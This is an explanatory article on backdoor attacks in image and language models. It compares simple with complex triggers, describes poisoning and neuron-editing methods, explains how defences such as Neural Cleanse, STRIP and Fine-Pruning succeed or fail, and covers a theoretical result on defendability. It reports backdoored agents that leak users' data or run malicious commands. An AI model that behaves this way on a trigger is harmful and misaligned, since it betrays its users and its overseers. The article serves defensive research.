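# Whether backdoor defences tested on simple triggers also work on complex ones

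## What a backdoor trigger is, and what makes one complex

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a feature or pattern an attacker has chosen. The model works as users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. For example, a backdoored image classifier might name road signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, and a backdoored chatbot might answer helpfully unless a message contains a certain phrase. Researchers have studied such attacks on neural networks since about 2017 and have proposed many defences. They have tested most of these defences on the simplest kinds of trigger, such as a small block of pixels in a fixed place or a set phrase.

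A simple trigger is a localised pattern that is the same in every input. A complex trigger differs from this in at least one way. For example, it may spread over the whole input, change from one input to the next, or be a feature of the input's meaning. Whether a defence that works on simple triggers also works on complex ones depends on which properties of the trigger the defence relies on.

### One backdoor, from training data to road sign

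*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who outsources the training of a neural network to a company. The user sends a description of the network, and the company returns the trained weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The user then tests the network on images the company has never had, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A dishonest company therefore has to plant its backdoor while keeping accuracy on those images at or above that level.

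Their main example is a system that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The training set held 8,612 American images. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of these images, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and relabelled the altered stop signs as "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the altered and unaltered images together. Altering training examples like this is called poisoning. Training pushes the network towards whatever predicts the labels, and in the poisoned set a yellow square on a stop sign predicts "speed limit" perfectly.

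The backdoored network scored 89.3% on ordinary images, close enough to a clean network's 90.0% to pass the user's check. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user with no clean network for comparison would hardly notice. When the yellow square was present, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked as well as the square. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

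An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but also by tampering with the training code or the model itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, hid the attack in the training code, which makes its own poisoned examples while the model trains. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses hijacking coding agents through poisoned data sets and through poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that other people download and build on. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), the attacker edits fewer than ten neurons of a capable model.

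### Notation, and two numbers to measure a backdoor by

In this section, f is the model and T is the trigger function, which adds the trigger to an input x to produce T(x). The attacker wants f(T(x)) to equal some target output t, while f(x) stays correct. If the attacker alters n of the N training examples, the poisoning rate is ρ = n/N. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use much the same notation in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. They also note that the attacker need not change any labels; a "clean-label" attack alters only the inputs.

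Poisoning rates vary widely between experiments. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 (roughly one in 12,000). *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which tests a method for removing backdoors from text classifiers, poisons 10% of all examples outside the target class.

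Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. Its test set might contain 50 photographs of stop signs, 30 of warning signs and 20 of speed-limit signs. If the model labels 92 of the 100 original photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. The ASR is measured by adding the square to the 80 photographs that do not show speed-limit signs. If the model labels 76 of them "speed limit", the ASR is 76/80, or 95%.

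That count leaves out the 20 real speed-limit signs because including them could make a perfect repair look like a partial failure. Suppose a defence removes the backdoor completely, and the repaired model mistakes 2 of the 80 other signs for speed-limit signs, as any imperfect classifier might. The ASR is then 2.5%. If the 20 real speed-limit signs were included and the model labelled 19 of them correctly, the ASR would rise to 21%. Even the 2.5% means little unless it is compared with how often a model that never had a backdoor gives the target output on the same inputs.

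### Five ways for a trigger to be complex

A simple image trigger fits a short formula. Let m be a mask, with a 1 at every pixel that the patch covers and a 0 elsewhere, and let p hold the colours of the patch. Then

T(x) = x · (1 − m) + p · m

pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the picture stays as it was, and inside it the patch replaces the picture. The trigger is simple because m is small and because m and p are the same for every x. In text, the counterpart is a fixed string that the attacker inserts.

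Some triggers cover the whole input instead of adding a patch. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps each image very slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The warp comes from a four-by-four grid of control points. Each point gets a small random shift, and the shifts are smoothed into a field that determines where each pixel takes its colour from. The attacker chooses this field once and uses it for every image, but which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image. The attack success rate was close to 100% on all four data sets tested. People asked to spot the altered images missed 38.6% of the warped ones, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch.

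In that experiment, the network at first learned the tiny pixel-level traces that warping leaves behind rather than the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for an unusually small patch able to make the network assign every image to one class, detected the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with slightly different warps and correct labels, so that only the exact warp would set off the backdoor. A trigger can thus be complex in design while what the network learns from it is fairly simple. The added images also make the final version partly an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it must evade. If a defence fails against it, the shape of the trigger may not be the only reason.

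A trigger in text can also be spread across a whole sentence. HiddenKiller, an attack covered in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), paraphrases each poisoned sentence to fit a rare grammatical template: a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. "When the film ended, the audience left" fits this template. The trigger is the template rather than any single word, so two poisoned sentences need not share any words.

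A trigger can also depend on the input. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network, the generator g, produces a pattern g(x) for each image x. Different images must get clearly different patterns, and a pattern made for one image must not work on another. To enforce the second requirement, the training set includes images that carry another image's pattern but keep their own correct label. ASR exceeded 99% on all three data sets. When a picture carried another image's pattern, the network still labelled it correctly 88.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 96.8% of the time on a set of traffic signs, so the patterns were mostly, though not entirely, tied to their own images.

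The text example comes from *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021). A language model generates a closing sentence to fit each text, and that sentence is the trigger. But any sentence from the same language model will activate the backdoor, so the victim model may have learned to recognise the generator's style, which would be one feature common to all the triggers.

A trigger can vary between inputs without depending on them. In the simplest technique in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), the attacker draws each trigger at random from a preset distribution, regardless of the image. This is closer to a large set of simple triggers, any of which can activate the backdoor.

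A semantic trigger lies in what the input means or depicts. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of a classifier that labels every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. No two photographs of purple cars have the same pixels, and the attacker doesn't need to alter a photograph to trigger the backdoor. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in training photographs, so that the glasses are part of the scene. In text, the StyleBkd attack, which is also included in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible or of poetry without changing their content. Style is a looser property than topic, but it also has no exact form.

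Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that inputs with a semantic trigger must be a small fraction of ordinary inputs. The main task and the backdoor require different outputs on those inputs, so a common trigger would lower clean accuracy and reveal the backdoor.

Other triggers combine several conditions. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained language-model agents to leak a user's stored data when a request contained every word in a set of one to five keywords, in any order and any position. One set was "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP", video-streaming terms that naturally appear together. With their smallest model, ASR on streaming requests rose from 94.3% for one keyword to 97.9% for five, while the false activation rate fell from 1.2% to 0.1%.

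Those figures do not quite show that the backdoor needs every keyword. Zhang and Pei counted false activations on 5,000 general-purpose requests, few of which would contain even two of the three streaming terms, so a model that fired on any two would score nearly as well. The rising ASR also fits a model that needs only some of the keywords. If all were necessary, each extra one would be another chance to miss, whereas if they were only clues, extra ones should help. A sharper test would use requests with all the keywords but one. The same caution applies to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), which combines the HiddenKiller template with the subjunctive mood in every poisoned sentence. That does not by itself make both features necessary. The training data would also need correctly labelled sentences with only one of the features, much as WaNet needed its nearly-right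 warps. In images, a purple car is already a small conjunction, since neither a white car nor a purple flower should set off the backdoor.

The last kind of complexity is in the computation needed to recognise the trigger. A trigger might be a code, contained in part of the input, that must pass a cryptographic check and that nobody can forge without a secret key. The code could be hidden in the least significant digits of an image's pixel values, or in the choice between synonyms in a text.

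### Why a random string is simple and a topic is not

Researchers often conflate these properties. In *BI-GRPO*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with the trigger word "SUDO", then repeated the attack with the string "SkC&7qs" and with a row of question marks. They call the last two "complex triggers", but both are fixed strings and are as simple as "SUDO" in every respect that matters here. The seven-character string is hard to guess, because 95 printable characters allow about 70 trillion strings of that length. However, anyone who has the string can find it in a text with a single search, since it is the same each time.

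"Any request about tax law" is the opposite case. It takes five words to state and any adult can apply it, yet it has no fixed pattern. One such request may mention deductions and another may describe a house sale without using the word "tax" at all. Length and strangeness therefore say little about complexity in the sense that matters for a defence, and the separate kinds of complexity come in almost any combination:

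| Trigger | Where it sits | Same form in every input? | Depends on meaning? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on a sign | One place | Yes | No | One |
| The string "SkC&7qs" | One place | Yes | No | One |
| One slight warp of the image | Everywhere | Yes, as a rule for moving pixels | No | One |
| Closing sentence written to fit the text | One place | No | No | One |
| "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" in one request | Scattered | Yes, the same words | No | Three |
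| Any request about tax law | Anywhere | No | Yes | One |

The table leaves out visibility because it is separate from complexity. A fixed patch is a simple trigger even when it is too faint for people to see, and a purple car is a complex trigger even though it is in plain view.

Other terms need the same care as "complex". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use "complex backdoors" for backdoors whose output varies, such as one that switches a model from counting faces to identifying people. The trigger for such a backdoor may be a single pixel. Zhang and Pei use "trigger complexity" to mean the number of keywords, and they call their keyword sets semantic, although a program could check for them without understanding their meaning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also count a film review that mentions a certain name as a semantic trigger, because such reviews occur without the attacker's help. Under the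 definition used here, a name is a set phrase and therefore simple. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) divides all triggers into artificial and semantic ones, which would put the yellow square and the per-image pattern in the same class.

Some triggers are hard to classify. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses that activated the backdoor on different faces and from different angles, while another pair did not. The trigger was therefore one particular object whose appearance varied. Abbasi and colleagues list glasses as an example of a semantic trigger, but a few pages later they discuss the same attack under patches.

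### What a defence has to do

A defender may want to detect whether a model has a backdoor, catch triggered inputs as they arrive, or remove the backdoor and keep the model. A defence can succeed at one of these tasks and be useless for another, and a claim that its results also hold for a new kind of trigger means something different for each task.

Detecting a backdoored model means judging the model as a whole, usually before anyone deploys it. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 models with patch triggers and 5 of 100 clean models. Testing whether this result carries over to warps requires a new batch of models with warp triggers and the same detection threshold. Clean models have no trigger to vary, so the 5 false alarms stay the same and only the 90 detections can differ. If the detector flags about 90 of 100 new models, the result carries over; if it flags 5, it does no better than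 it does on clean models. Neural Cleanse shows how such a result can depend on the trigger's form, because its search is based on the assumption that one small patch works on every image.

Defences that catch triggered inputs run while the model is in use. One such defence, STRIP, overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks how the predictions change. The predictions for an ordinary image vary widely, while a strong patch keeps producing the same one. A result for this kind of defence carries over to complex triggers if it still catches about the same share of triggered inputs while rejecting the same share of ordinary ones. Semantic triggers make these shares harder to count, because an input can be both triggered and ordinary. If the trigger is a purple car, an unaltered photograph of one is a triggered input, but a defence that rejects it refuses service to someone who did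 nothing wrong.

Removal defences start with a model that has, or may have, a backdoor. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that they contain the backdoor. To show that a defence also works on a new backdoor, a test must start with a high ASR, reduce it to about the level of a clean model, and preserve clean accuracy. If the trigger varies, the test also needs instances that the repair didn't use, such as new sentences in the same template or new requests on the same topic, because the repair might remove only the model's response to the instances it used. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses three triggers. Two are simple (rare words and a set phrase), so only the third, the HiddenKiller template, can provide evidence about a complex trigger, and that evidence applies to sentence structure, not to topics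 or conjunctions.

*Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. Chang, Gao and colleagues explicitly restrict the defence to visible, handmade patterns that are the same in every image and unrelated to the image's content. They also assume that the defender knows roughly how large the pattern is. A warp does not fit the assumption about size, and a trigger such as a purple car meets almost none of these conditions.

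## The argument that simple triggers are enough because triggers must be learned

It is easy to complain that researchers keep testing defences on patches and set phrases, but there is a case for doing so. An attacker can think up any trigger, but the backdoor exists only if the network learns to respond to it, and networks learn some things much more readily than others. Step by step, the argument is:

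1. An attacker who installs a backdoor through training has to teach it with a limited number of poisoned examples.
2. From limited examples, training picks up simple features most readily.
3. The triggers that take hold are therefore simple to the network, however elaborate they look to people.
4. A defence only has to deal with what the network has learned, so a defence that works on simple triggers also works on the backdoors that attackers can realistically install.

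This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have set out all four steps together. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) come close to the claim about simple features, writing that constant triggers are relatively easy to install because they contain simpler patterns. Nguyen and Tran's experiment with warped images fits the claim that triggers end up simple to the network, because their network at first learned only pixel-level traces of the warp. The final step usually goes unstated, but anyone who tests a defence on patches and then recommends it against backdoors in general must assume something like it.

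In the argument's steps about training, "simple" means easy to learn, but the triggers used in the tests are simple in the sense of being fixed, localised patterns. If a trigger can be easy to learn and still vary between inputs or depend on the input's meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if training favours features that are easy to learn.

### Simple triggers as a first test

Hughes, Xing and colleagues make the more modest claim, in a July 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, that defences which fail on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. They trained a few hundred language models with backdoors and then tried to find the triggers. They consider their attacks unrealistic in many ways but still useful as a baseline for this reason.

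On this view, tests on simple triggers serve to rule out defences. If six out of ten defences fail on a single fixed word, there is no need to test those six on topics or writing styles. The other four still need the harder test, which researchers could skip if they accepted the learnability argument. Hughes and colleagues do run the harder test. One of their methods tries the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary to see which set off the bad behaviour, and they expect it to fail on triggers not made of particular words, even where it works on simple ones.

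### Whether networks learn simple triggers more readily

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured how quickly image classifiers pick up a backdoor. They trained each classifier to minimise

L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · Ω

L is the loss, a measure of the classifier's errors. Ω grows with the size of the classifier's weights, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large weights to keep the classifier simple. β scales the influence of the poisoned examples, from none at β = 0 to full at β = 1. The learning curve shows the loss on triggered test images as β rises. A steep fall near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor easily.

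The curves fell faster when the patch was larger (6 × 6 pixels instead of 3 × 3 on handwritten digits, or 16 × 16 instead of 8 × 8 on small photographs) and when a faint overlaid pattern was made more visible. With a large enough λ, some classifiers kept high accuracy on clean images but hardly learned the backdoor. So a network whose complexity is tightly limited may indeed fail to learn a trigger.

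But these triggers were easy to learn because their signal was strong. A large patch is less localised than a small one, and the overlaid pattern spanned the whole image, which makes it complex under the definition used here. Cinà and colleagues used only patches and overlaid patterns, so their curves don't show how readily a network learns a trigger that depends on meaning. A patch's appearance seems to matter little. *BadDet+* (2026), which covers attacks on systems that locate objects in images, replaces a blue square with green, red, yellow and multi-coloured ones, mostly with minimal effect. The main exception was one detector whose general accuracy dropped more with the multi-coloured square, possibly because that pattern was harder to learn.

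An experiment from July 2026 compared more varied triggers in CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python code. The researchers trained 61 versions of it, most of them on poisoned data. Three triggers were comments in the code, such as "# audit: security-reviewed". The other five changed the code's structure by renaming a variable, adding a prefix to a function's name, replacing a number with a sum (2 becomes 1+1), or inserting one of two pieces of code that do nothing. In each case the backdoor made the model write a malicious line.

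With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the average ASR was 90.7% for the comments and 31.0% for the structural triggers. The number of examples per trigger does not explain this gap. The researchers divided the poisoned examples among all the triggers in a model, so each structural trigger had fewer than each comment. But with only 1% poisoned, the comments still reached 82.8% with at most 59 examples each, fewer than the 177 that each structural trigger had at 5%. Even when a model had to learn only one structural trigger, from about 885 examples, the average ASR was 52.1%.

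The models also had trouble telling the structural triggers apart. Each trigger had an assigned malicious line. Comment triggers produced their own line 89.3% of the time and another comment's line 0.33% of the time, while structural triggers produced their own line 29.2% of the time and another structural trigger's line 23.4% of the time. The 23.4% is somewhat inflated, because two pairs of structural triggers shared a malicious line and the researchers counted some correct responses as confusion. The evidence is cleaner for the five models trained on a single structural trigger, four of which responded to structural triggers they had never seen, at rates between 35% and 55%. They seem to have learned to recognise something like odd-looking code in general instead of the particular change. The model trained on all five structural triggers also produced a malicious line for about one in six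 ordinary prompts.

This is good evidence that a network may replace an elaborate trigger with a cruder one, but weaker evidence about how simple triggers compare with complex ones. The researchers call the comments "semantic", but a set comment is a fixed string and therefore a simple trigger, as are the two inserted pieces of code. In models trained on only one of these pieces of code at a 5% poisoning rate, one piece reached 66.5% and the other 40.5%. The lower figure is about the same as the 40.0% for replacing numbers with sums, a trigger that does vary with the input. Models that had seen only the exact comments also responded to 14.5% to 22% of inputs with an English paraphrase of them, so they had learned more than a string.

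The same experiment also shows that the modest claim is only a rule of thumb, because two defences would do worse on the comment triggers, which were easier to learn, than on the structural ones. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors by resetting the most heavily altered of 80 groups of trained weights. Resetting five groups removed every structural backdoor but left one of the three comment backdoors with an ASR of 87.5%, and removing all three took ten groups. A defender who looked for malicious lines in answers to ordinary prompts would also catch the structural backdoors more easily, because their triggers caused false activations on 17.5% of such prompts, against 2.0% for the comments.

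### Learnable by which model, and from what data

Training picks up simple features most readily, but it may pick up others too. Pathmanathan and colleagues searched for triggers that vary from prompt to prompt but that a language model can still learn. They used a generator model to rewrite prompts and trained two other models, with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters (weights), to tell the rewritten prompts from the originals. The generator scored well when it preserved the prompt's meaning and when the larger model recognised the rewritten version but the smaller one did not.

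Without the small model, the generator tended to insert the same string into every prompt, as the premise about simple features predicts. With the small model, it produced paraphrases specific to each prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues then used these paraphrases to poison 1% to 5% of the data for a training stage meant to make models refuse harmful requests. The paraphrases were slightly harder to install than a constant sentence but achieved comparable attack success rates. They also worked on two models from other developers that had not been used to train the generator.

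Rewriting prompts in an informal style did not reliably install a backdoor, but when the researchers put a style-based generator through the same process, its paraphrases did. The first result alone would have looked like evidence that style triggers are too complex to learn in this setting. Because an attacker can search for complex triggers that a model does learn, the argument has to cover those as well as the ones people happen to think of.

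The gap between the large and the small model also means that no fixed line separates learnable triggers from unlearnable ones. The two models trained side by side, so the result shows only that the small one learned more slowly, and it might eventually have learned the paraphrases. Cinà and colleagues found a similar difference between two image classifiers. After ten passes through training data that was 5% poisoned, the backdoor worked on 41.6% of triggered images in ResNet18 and on 72.0% in the larger ResNet50. A trigger that fails in a small test model may therefore work in a larger one.

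Defences had mixed results against the paraphrased triggers. In one test, the defender had found up to 1,000 of them and retrained the model to ignore them. The backdoor survived this far better than one with a constant trigger did. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well despite deliberate disturbances to its activations, greatly weakened both backdoors. Retraining probably worked less well on the paraphrases because it depends on having the right examples of the trigger text, which latent adversarial training does not need.

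The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

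In these experiments the researchers varied the size of the model, the amount of clean data and the backdoor behaviour, but not the kind of trigger. In a second set, the behaviour was switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and it is also an open question whether more complex triggers do. The figure of 250 applies to a fixed string that produces gibberish, and there is no obvious way to convert it into a figure for a trigger that is a topic or a combination of conditions.

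Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on text with 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the punctuation string on 10.5%.

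Taken at face value, this result is the reverse of what the argument predicts, because few triggers are simpler than a fixed string of punctuation. But the comparison is uneven, because the path appeared naturally in the user's own request, while the rare string sat in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. Placing the string directly in the request raised its success rate only to 12.5%, but the string still had nothing to do with the task. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were absent from the training data, but every path contained the same word, so the model may have learned to respond just to that word. Hu and colleagues did not test triggers that combine several conditions.

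Their results do show that whether a model learns a trigger depends on more than the trigger itself. When the poisoned documents stated the link between the path and the command as a fact, the 4-billion-parameter model reached the 92.7% success rate given above. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant followed the link, the same model with the same trigger and the same amount of poison reached 3.2%. Success also rose with model size. With the documents that stated the link as a fact, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This attack also needed much more poison than the gibberish experiments did. With 2,500 documents, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

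### A trigger that is easy to learn can still be hard to find

Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor that responds to requests about tax law. The network learned this from labelled examples, perhaps a few hundred requests about tax paired with the bad behaviour. The defender may have only the finished model, which may give no sign that tax matters more than gardening or medieval history. A concept that takes few examples to teach may therefore take many guesses to find, just as a password that is easy to memorise can be hard to guess.

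This difficulty already arises with simple triggers. Hughes and colleagues struggled to recover even short fixed triggers consistently, although they assumed the defender knows what behaviour to look for.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two fixed triggers in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a model. One trigger contained "RFC", the label for a series of technical documents about the internet. The other was a longer, more natural phrase with no rare word. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the first trigger and 79% of the time on average with the second, so the longer phrase was harder to learn.

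It was also much harder to find. The model with the "RFC" trigger responded to many similar references, and a defender could catch it with a reasonable set of test prompts, such as technical citations, role-play requests and appeals to authority. The same prompts would almost always miss the longer phrase. An attacker might well give up a fifth of the success rate for that. The argument doesn't account for this trade, because it assumes that attackers use whatever trigger is easiest for a model to learn.

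However, a defender may not need the exact trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) presents evidence that, after backdoor training, other small changes to an image can also set off the backdoor. Finding any one of them would be enough to detect the backdoor. This is the best reason to think that a defence could catch a complex trigger by finding a simpler substitute. So far, though, the substitutes work only on the image and model they were made for. The search for them also follows the model's internal direction associated with the original trigger, which a defender looking for an unknown trigger would not have. Theorems that connect learnability with detection concern recognising a triggered input when it arrives, not working out the trigger in advance.

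### Backdoors that skip training

This argument assumes that the attacker can add only a limited number of poisoned examples. That is realistic for someone who plants documents on the web, but not for the dishonest training company that Gu and colleagues considered, which can poison as much data as it likes and also change the training procedure. Nguyen and Tran's image-specific patterns came from such an attack, in which the attacker trained the pattern generator and the classifier together.

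An attacker who can alter the finished weights may not need to train the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack developed at Microsoft. It edits fewer than ten neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary inputs, so that they respond to the trigger and make the model output a chosen command. The attacker calculates the new weights directly. An optional short round of training, limited to those neurons, mainly reduces side effects on ordinary inputs. In a model with 8 billion parameters, editing seven neurons using 23 examples gave an attack success rate of at least 98.8%.

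An attack like this depends little on which features ordinary training would pick up from a few poisoned examples. It may have another limit, because the edited neurons can respond only to what the earlier layers already compute about the input. But a capable language model computes a great deal about topic and style, so that limit might not exclude many complex triggers. This is untested, since Zeng and colleagues used ordinary strings as triggers in their experiments.

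They also tested ways to detect the edits, using 114 edited models and 103 unedited (clean) ones. They asked two AI systems to inspect each model's weights without a clean copy for comparison. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited models but gave no verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% of the edited models and wrongly called 41.2% of them clean. A purpose-built detector did better, using five measurements of the weights in the last layer that Lazarus edits, such as how strongly a neuron can push the output towards a particular word. On the models set aside for testing, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

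The detector does not search for the trigger, so a complex trigger would not necessarily make the edit harder to detect. It does depend on the editing method. All 114 edited models came from applying the same family of edits to three original models, and many differed only in their training settings. Zeng and colleagues split these models at random between training and testing, so the detector had probably been trained on models very similar to most of the edited models it was tested on.

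## What has been proved about learnability and backdoor defence

The case for testing only on simple triggers relies on an informal link between what a network can learn and what a defence can handle. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves a link of this kind, but it concerns how hard the whole model is to learn rather than the trigger. The attacker in the paper may change the model in any way, so the results also cover backdoors inserted without training.

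### The backdoor game

They define "defendable" through a game. The players use functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, and every function must come from a fixed class F. For example, F might contain all decision trees with at most 100 leaves, or all neural networks of a certain shape. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D, which determines how often each input occurs.
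2. Chance picks the trigger x\* by drawing one input from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender then accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if f\* breaks the rules of move 3. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, but never sees both f and f\*. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

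The backdoored function has to belong to F, which limits the attacker. Suppose F contains only rules that flag every payment above some threshold, and the attacker starts with a threshold of £500. If x\* is a payment of £9,000, the attacker can change its label only by raising the threshold past £9,000. This also changes the label of every payment in between, which is probably far more than ε allows. The attacker can stay within ε only when x\* is near £500, so a defender who accepts everything will nearly always win.

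The trigger in this game is one whole input, not a pattern added to many inputs, but f\* may also differ from f on other inputs. For example, an attacker who has to change the label of one photograph of a purple car could choose an f\* that labels every purple car a bird, as long as purple cars make up no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.

### VC dimension and PAC learning

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that flag payments above a threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can flag a single payment or leave it alone, depending on the threshold, but they can't flag a £100 payment without also flagging a £200 one. Rules that flag payments between a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two payments in all four ways, but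 they can't flag the smallest and largest of three payments without also flagging the middle one.

F "shatters" a set of k inputs if it contains a function for each of the 2^k ways of labelling them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that F shatters. If F shatters 1,000 inputs, a learner that knows the labels of 999 of them can infer nothing about the label of the last. This is why d indicates how many examples a learner needs.

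Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, defines "learnable" exactly. A learner receives random inputs from D, labelled by an unknown function f in F, and produces a guess h. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − β ("probably"), h disagrees with f on at most a fraction α of inputs ("approximately correct"). It must be able to do this for every f and D, and for any α and β above zero. For threshold rules, the learner can set its threshold at the smallest flagged payment in its examples. It then errs only on payments between the true threshold and its own, which are probably rare because none appeared in the examples.

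The number of examples needed is roughly d/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning is efficient if the running time is also at most polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β. Some classes can be learned from few examples, but as far as anyone knows, doing so takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Retraining on small samples and voting

The defender has one function f′ and one input x′, and would like to know what the original function would output on x′. Christiano and colleagues estimate this as follows:

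1. Draw a small random sample of inputs and label them by running f′.
2. Train a new function on this sample and use it to predict the label of x′.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote disagrees with f′(x′).

If f′ is the original function, the vote will usually match its answer. If f′ is backdoored, it still agrees with the original on nearly all inputs, so most small samples contain only labels the original would have given. The functions retrained on those samples then behave like the original, and their vote on x\* exposes the changed answer by differing from it.

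The samples have to be small because each input has a chance of up to ε of carrying a corrupted label, meaning one on which f and f\* disagree. With k inputs, the chance of at least one corrupted label is up to

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For 100 inputs, this is about 1% at ε = 1/10,000 and about 87% at ε = 1/50. But the samples also have to be large enough to learn from. The proof uses a learner by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that errs on at most d/(k + 1) of inputs on average when its k examples are clean. The two requirements pull in opposite directions:

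| Inputs per sample | Corrupted samples, ε = 1/10,000 | Corrupted samples, ε = 1/50 | Learner's error limit, d = 1 | Learner's error limit, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% | 9% | No guarantee |
| 100 | 1% | 87% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |

At ε = 1/10,000, samples of 1,000 work reasonably well for both classes. At ε = 1/50, the defender can still use samples of 10 if d = 1, but no sample size works if d = 50. In general, a suitable size exists when ε is small compared with 1/d.

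The main theorem makes this exact. With unlimited computing time, the highest confidence a defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) stands for dε multiplied by a factor that stays between two constants. The full proof in Christiano and colleagues gives the constants: the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can hold any defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to one half if that is larger. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best confidence is therefore between 98.5% and 99.95%. At ε = 1/500, no defender can do better than a coin toss against the worst attacker.

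That attacker uses a set of d inputs that F shatters. Since F contains every labelling of the set, the attacker can start with a random one and change only the label of x\*. The result is another random labelling, so the defender has nothing unusual to detect.

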